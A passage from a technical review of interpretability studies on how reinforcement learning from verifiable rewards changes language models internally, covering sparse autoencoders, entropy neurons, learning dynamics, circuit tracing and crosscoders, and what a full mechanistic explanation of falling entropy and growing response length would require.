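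Nagar and Tan used sparse autoencoders to find which properties of a board organized the activations of the best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They projected the activations onto a plane and measured how cleanly different kinds of board separated along its main axis. In layer 12, the separation by whose turn it was fell from 5,285 to 316 during training, while the separation by stage of the game rose from 274 to 2,330. The separation by strategic situation, such as having to block the opponent, rose only from 82 to 194, and the separation by symmetry stayed close to zero. They conclude that training changed which concepts dominate without adding or removing any, and that the model mainly learned to use information already stated in the question.

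The conclusion depends heavily on the projection method, t-SNE, which is designed to keep similar points together and whose axes have no fixed meaning from one checkpoint to the next. A strategic concept could be present in the activations without lying along the main axis. Finding information in a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. In the same study, the activations perfectly distinguished impossible boards from possible ones, yet the model still chose ordinary moves on the impossible boards.

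*SAEPO* (2026) also found that most features remain after training. It gave the same mathematics and code responses to Qwen3-1.7B-Base before and after reinforcement learning, so any difference had to come from the model. The trained models kept 94.3% to 97.1% of the 1,000 most frequently active features. This share is higher than in Du and colleagues' run, but the two figures measure different things, because *SAEPO* counts the most frequently active features over whole responses, while Du and colleagues compare the features active at the end of a question.

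*SAEPO* used a general autoencoder that it kept frozen during training, so the autoencoder's dictionary has no entry for a feature that appears only later. Du and colleagues' shared autoencoder also learned from the trained checkpoints, so it could in principle contain such a feature. They announce a synthetic test of whether reinforcement learning can create new features but report no results. The evidence that existing features survive is therefore stronger than the evidence that no new ones form.

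### Old operations at new times

The increase in words such as "wait" may likewise mean that training adds an ability to check and revise, or that it leads the model to use an existing ability more often. Ward and colleagues (2025) studied a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had learned to reason by imitating R1. They found a direction in the original Llama model's activations that made the reasoning model backtrack when they added it, but adding it to the original model did not have this effect. Reasoning training had connected an existing direction to a new behavior.

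Venhoff and colleagues (2025) steered base models towards particular reasoning steps at selected moments, without changing any weights, and closed much of the performance gap with reasoning models. They argue that base models already know how to carry out these steps, and that training mostly teaches them when to do so. However, a reasoning model chose the moments, so the base models did not have to decide for themselves when to use each step.

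Both results are consistent with the earlier findings that arithmetic features faded in the starting model but stayed active after GRPO, and that training mostly promotes tokens that were already likely under the base model. But Ward and colleagues' reasoning model learned by copying another model's text, which contained far more reflection than it would have produced itself. Reinforcement learning starts from the reflection the model already samples, so it may change the network differently.

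### Neurons that regulate confidence

*Entropy neurons* are a natural place to look for an explanation of the fall in entropy. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) examined these neurons, which adjust how certain an ordinary language model's predictions are. They have large output weights but hardly favor any token over another. They work through the normalization step before the output, which rescales the activations to a standard size. When an entropy neuron adds a large component that has almost no direct effect on the logits, the normalization shrinks everything else, and the logits move closer together.

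The effect resembles raising the sampling temperature. In the earlier example with "thus", "but" and "suppose" at 70%, 20% and 10%, halving the logits changes the probabilities to about 52%, 28% and 20%. Entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.02 nats, and the tokens keep the same ranking. To measure such effects, the 2024 study held the activation of one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, at its average value and recorded how the output changed.

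Reinforcement learning could lower entropy by making entropy neurons less active, without changing which token the model prefers. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared these neurons in base models and their post-trained versions. To identify them, it took the quarter of neurons in each model's last layer with the largest weights, then picked the ten with the least direct effect on the logits. The lists for base and post-trained models overlapped heavily, and the neurons they shared had very similar weights. The paper concludes that entropy neurons can't explain why the models differ in confidence.

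That conclusion goes further than the comparison supports. A neuron's output depends on its input as well as its own weights, so changes in earlier layers could make it more or less active even if its weights stay the same. Comparing finished models also can't show what happens as entropy falls. Recording the neurons' activity at each checkpoint of a GRPO run would show whether it changes along with entropy. Resetting that activity to the base model's level would show how much of the lost entropy comes back.

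## Why have the curves not been traced to internal mechanisms?

Researchers have found changed weights, attention heads and features inside trained networks, but none of the studies described so far traces such a change from the update that caused it to a fall in entropy or a rise in response length. Tracing such a change is difficult because the curves are averages, each update changes predictions in many places at once, interpretability tools work best on short texts, and few training runs are open to outside inspection.

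### Many internal changes can give the same average

Suppose a model writes 1,000-token responses. Its entropy is 0.075 nats at each of 800 routine positions and 1.2 nats at each of 200 forks, so its policy entropy averages 0.30 nats. The table shows two hypothetical models that training could produce from it, with entropies in nats.

| | Each routine token | Each fork | Policy entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
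| Before training | 0.075 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| Model A | 0.0375 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Model B | 0.075 | 0 at 125 forks, 1.2 at the other 75 | 0.15 |

A few neurons in the last layer could roughly produce model A by scaling up all the logits, as lowering the sampling temperature does. The ranking of tokens would stay the same at every position. In model B, earlier layers might have learned to recognize familiar kinds of problem, which settles the choice of method at 125 forks and changes nothing else. Both models have the same entropy curve, and they also have the same length curve because both still write 1,000 tokens.

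Two models with the same average response length can also differ in how much they write on each question. One may write 1,000 tokens on every question, while the other writes 400 on the easy half and 1,600 on the hard half.

Measurements at individual positions would distinguish model A from model B. A higher sampling temperature would restore model A's original choices, but it couldn't restore the alternatives at forks that model B has settled. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature, the trained model's pass@k stayed below the base model's, so real training does more than the uniform sharpening in model A. *Sparse but Critical* argues that accuracy, reward and response length give limited insight into how behavior changes, so it compares models token by token.

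Even a complete record of token probabilities wouldn't identify the mechanism. Model B could settle on one option at a fork through attention heads that pick out a key phrase in the question, or through neurons that suppress the alternatives, and the probabilities could be identical. Different training runs may well reach similar accuracy by changing different weights, since *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) argues that RLVR can produce its gains by training only a small, randomly chosen part of the network. The changes may vary less when all the weights are trained, since Zhu and colleagues found that training had changed overlapping sets of weights in five versions of one model.

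### One update moves many positions

The covariance derivation treats the logits in each context as free parameters. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also analyzes RLVR with a table that has separate parameters for each question. Such a table can't capture how training on one question can change a network's answer to another, since all of the network's predictions use the same weights.

The study of *learning dynamics* asks how training on one example changes predictions on others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derived a formula for language models, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates in compact form. If the model trains on token $y$ in context $x$, its log-probabilities in another context $x'$ change by

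$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the other terms are as follows.

- $\mathcal{G}(x,y)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits in the training context. It gives the direction in which those logits should move.
- $\mathcal{K}(x',x)$ is the *empirical neural tangent kernel*. It measures how strongly a weight change that moves the logits in $x$ also moves those in $x'$.
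- $\mathcal{A}(x')$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities.

A position-by-position theory sets the kernel to zero whenever the two contexts differ.

Such a theory still explains a good deal, including the *squeezing effect*, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes as a shift of probability from less likely tokens to more likely ones when training penalizes a token. This effect can occur at a single position. In the earlier example, one large step against "suppose" ($\eta A=-1$) lowers its probability from 10% to 2.4%, but "but" also drops, from 20% to 14%, and "thus" rises from 70% to 83%.

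Explaining other observations requires the kernel. Wu and colleagues saw responses get longer on questions with zero advantage, where a position-by-position theory predicts no change. Hao and colleagues saw entropy fall on test problems that were never part of training. The position-by-position theory also can't explain how an update that rewards a correct response could make that response less likely.

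Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, observed this last effect directly. For each question whose eight rollouts included both right and wrong answers, they applied one GRPO update on that question alone, measured how the probability of the correct responses changed, and then reset the weights. Many correct responses gained little, and some became less likely. When they removed the penalties on wrong responses, the gains were often several times larger.

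The smallest gains came on questions where the wrong responses were nearly right, or had the right answer in the wrong format. These responses share many steps with correct ones, so the network's hidden states (its internal activations at each position) are similar for both, and penalizing a wrong response also affects the correct one. The team proved that this interference grows with the similarity of the hidden states and of the prediction errors. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) uses the same theorem to study how individual tokens in correct and wrong responses affect the correct responses.

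Removing the penalties altogether by training only on correct responses lowered average performance by 1.3% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but reducing the penalty only on the interfering tokens improved accuracy in models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The theorem covers only part of the sharing between texts, because it assumes that each text's hidden state can move freely and that the texts share only the output layer.

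### Could shared weights cause the fall in entropy?

The output layer, for example, has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and the model uses the same row to compute that token's logit in every context. Larger weights in the row for "wait" can therefore make the word more likely on easy questions as well as hard ones.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) connects this to entropy. The final hidden states of different texts point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. If two hidden states have the same length and a similarity of 0.6, an update to the output layer that raises a token's logit by 0.1 in one context raises it by 0.06 in the other. This part of the update raises the rewarded token's logit in every context, even where the token fits poorly. Tomihari argues that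 rewarding sampled tokens tends to make the model more confident overall, because those tokens already have high probability.

The argument is incomplete because it does not establish that the spillover occurs mostly in contexts where the same token is already likely. Raising a token's logit lowers entropy only in those contexts.

In Tomihari's experiment, GRPO training of Pythia-2.8B steadily lowered the entropy of the first response token. This entropy was 1.52 after one epoch on high-reward data and 2.44 after one epoch on low-reward data. But a theory with free logits also predicts falling entropy when rewards favor likely tokens, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The rewards came from a learned model that scored responses to general instructions, not from checked answers to reasoning problems.

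*TraPO* (2025) extends the analysis to whole responses. It argues that correct answers to similar questions activate overlapping neurons, so reinforcing one also reinforces the others. Long reasoning could plausibly spread to easy questions this way. The analysis assumes the kernel stays nearly constant during training, an assumption from the theory of very wide networks.

Measuring the kernel would be a better test, but the full calculation is enormous. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the kernel for a single pair of positions has 22.5 billion entries, and a batch contains millions of positions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* therefore analyzes only the first token of a response. This simplification suits its subject, refusals of harmless requests, because the first token largely determines whether a model refuses, but many forks in reasoning come much later.

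### Tracing a fork through a long response

*Circuit tracing* is one of the most detailed methods for explaining a single prediction. It first replaces some of the network's layers with *transcoders*, small networks that express a layer's computation as a sparse set of features (*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, 2026). For one prompt, it then draws an *attribution graph* linking the input tokens to the active features and the features to the candidate next tokens. The weight of each link estimates how much its source contributes to its target. The graph describes the network with transcoders, so it only approximates the original.

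Tracing requires much more computation as the text gets longer. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) needed 20 minutes on an H100, a data-center processor, to compute one graph for a simple question about an image. At that speed, computing a graph for every token of a 10,000-token response would take 139 days. *CodeCircuit* (2026) skips prompts longer than 550 characters, roughly 140 tokens, even though its model has only 2 billion parameters.

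Even with faster processors, an attribution graph would explain only a single prediction. It might show why the model gave "but" a probability of 20% at a fork, but the effect of choosing that word depends on thousands of later tokens, sampled one after another, which the graph doesn't cover. Resampling the rest of the response from each option, as Zhao and colleagues did to measure forking value, shows how the choice affects success but not why the model preferred one option.

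*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a separate graph for each reasoning step, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* traces selected tokens to build a graph for a sentence. Both make long reasoning easier to analyze, but researchers still have to connect the graphs and choose what to trace.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) computes attributions on much longer reasoning, up to 16,384 tokens, in models of 14 to 26 billion parameters. For most of its models, it uses up to four responses per question and keeps only those where the reasoning improves on an immediate answer and the calculation fits in memory. These filters suit a study of how reasoning leads to an answer, but they would bias a study of response length because they tend to remove the longest responses and any reasoning that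 doesn't help.

### Comparing models before and after training

A *crosscoder* learns a shared list of features for two models, with a separate direction for each feature in each model. A feature whose direction has almost no length in the base model appears to be new in the trained one.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) identifies two ways a crosscoder can make a feature look new to the fine-tuned model when it isn't. In *Complete Shrinkage*, the sparsity penalty shrinks the feature's direction for the base model to zero even though the base model has the feature. In *Latent Decoupling*, the crosscoder represents the same concept with different features in the two models, so an old concept looks new. One crosscoder classified 265 of its 16,384 features as exclusive to the chat-tuned model. Many of them showed signs of these errors, though some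 were clearly distinct. Both errors also appeared in a comparison with a model fine-tuned for reasoning.

Some methods partly solve this problem. The same paper tests BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features instead of penalizing all of them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves separate sections of the feature list for each model, and reports that this isolates features exclusive to one model better than a standard crosscoder does. The reserved sections can still fill with features that aren't really new, so each feature in them needs a separate test.

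Steering provides such a test. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) used a crosscoder to find features that make the word "wait" more or less likely. Strengthening or weakening some of them made the model finish its answer or continue reasoning. This is direct evidence that internal features can control response length, but it doesn't show when those features formed or how much of the growth in length during training they explain.

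*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) claims to trace tool use learned through reinforcement learning to one internal feature. Tool use is easier to trace than policy entropy because a model either calls a tool or doesn't. Policy entropy combines thousands of choices about different subjects, and a single feature is less likely to control them all.

Another approach is to rebuild the trained model's abilities from the base model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), the steering study described earlier, Venhoff and colleagues recovered an average of about 76% of the performance gain for four models trained by reinforcement learning. They recovered far less for models that had learned to imitate another model's reasoning, so findings from imitation-trained models may not apply to RLVR. Recovering most of the gain is a strong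 result, but many different training paths could lead to the same final accuracy.

### Few runs to inspect

Explaining a curve requires checkpoints saved during training, and often even the final model isn't public. Wu and colleagues compared their 1.5-billion-parameter model with ten others and copied published scores for five of them because those five had no public checkpoints.

Some developers publish models from before and after reinforcement learning. Researchers have compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero with its base model, and OLMo-3 7B after supervised training with the same model after RLVR. To get checkpoints from within a run, most of the studies of model internals described earlier trained their own models. Even these checkpoints can be too far apart. Du and colleagues saved one every 50 steps, but most of the strengthening in their features happened before the first checkpoint.

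Storing checkpoints is manageable. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes in 16-bit format, so 200 checkpoints would need 2.8 terabytes. Saving only the weights that change would take much less, since Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the stored weights stay the same in a single step. The remaining 1% is 70 million weights, or about 0.4 gigabytes at six bytes each for value and position. To connect a change to the update behind it, researchers would also need the sampled responses and their rewards.

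Most studies of model internals examine one run per setting, usually in a Qwen model, so a mechanism they find could be specific to that run or model family. Zhao and colleagues' three DAPO runs differed only in the order of the training problems, yet their MATH500 scores varied widely. The companies with the most capable models generally publish neither their weights nor checkpoints from training, so outsiders can't test whether the same mechanisms operate in those models.

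### Is an account of the outputs enough?

Someone who only wants to train better models may not need an internal explanation. STEER, the method that Hao and colleagues built from their formula for token entropy, uses only quantities from the model's outputs and the training objective. It averaged 48.6% on six mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 44.2% for GRPO. When Hao and colleagues removed nearly all clipping, STEER still scored higher, 48.5% to 44.9%.

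The main results are averages of two runs, but the team selected each method's checkpoint by its accuracy on AIME 2024, one of the six benchmarks, which probably inflates all the scores. Still, STEER did well even though the formula tracks real entropy changes only loosely, so useful control apparently doesn't require an accurate theory of the outputs, let alone of the network.

That is a good reason to keep developing output-level methods, but these methods don't show what the model has learned. On a problem that resembles a familiar type but needs another method, model B may commit to the familiar method and fail, while model A can still try other methods. A test would reveal this difference only if it included such problems. Researchers who knew that model B had learned to recognize problem types would have a reason to include them.

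### What a full explanation would have to show

In the earlier example, the model chooses between "thus", "but" and "suppose". If training changes their probabilities from 70%, 20% and 10% to 95%, 4% and 1%, entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.22 nats, and the gap between the logits of "thus" and "but" grows from 1.25 to 3.17.

The explanation would have to start with the training updates and estimate how much each one widened the gap. The estimates should add up to about 1.9. Some of the change may come from rewards at this fork, and some from training at other positions, which affects the fork through shared weights. If the question was never used in training, all of the change must come from training on other questions.

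It would then have to identify the components responsible for the change, such as particular heads, neurons or features. Restoring their base-model activity at this position in the trained network should narrow the gap, and copying their trained activity into the base model should widen it. Changing random components by a similar amount should have much less effect. Resampling the response after "thus" and after "but" would show whether the new preference affects accuracy or length.

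In a 1,000-token response, a fall of 0.58 nats at one fork lowers the average entropy by less than 0.0006 nats, so a drop of 0.15 nats in policy entropy would take about 260 such positions. To explain the entropy curve, researchers would therefore have to restore the same components across many responses and at successive checkpoints, and measure how much of the lost entropy returns. They would need to keep the text fixed for this comparison. To explain the length curve, they would have to let the model write new responses and see whether these get shorter.

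The last test is to repeat the training run with those components frozen. If entropy still falls along the same curve, the network can produce the decline in another way, and the original explanation applies only to the first run.
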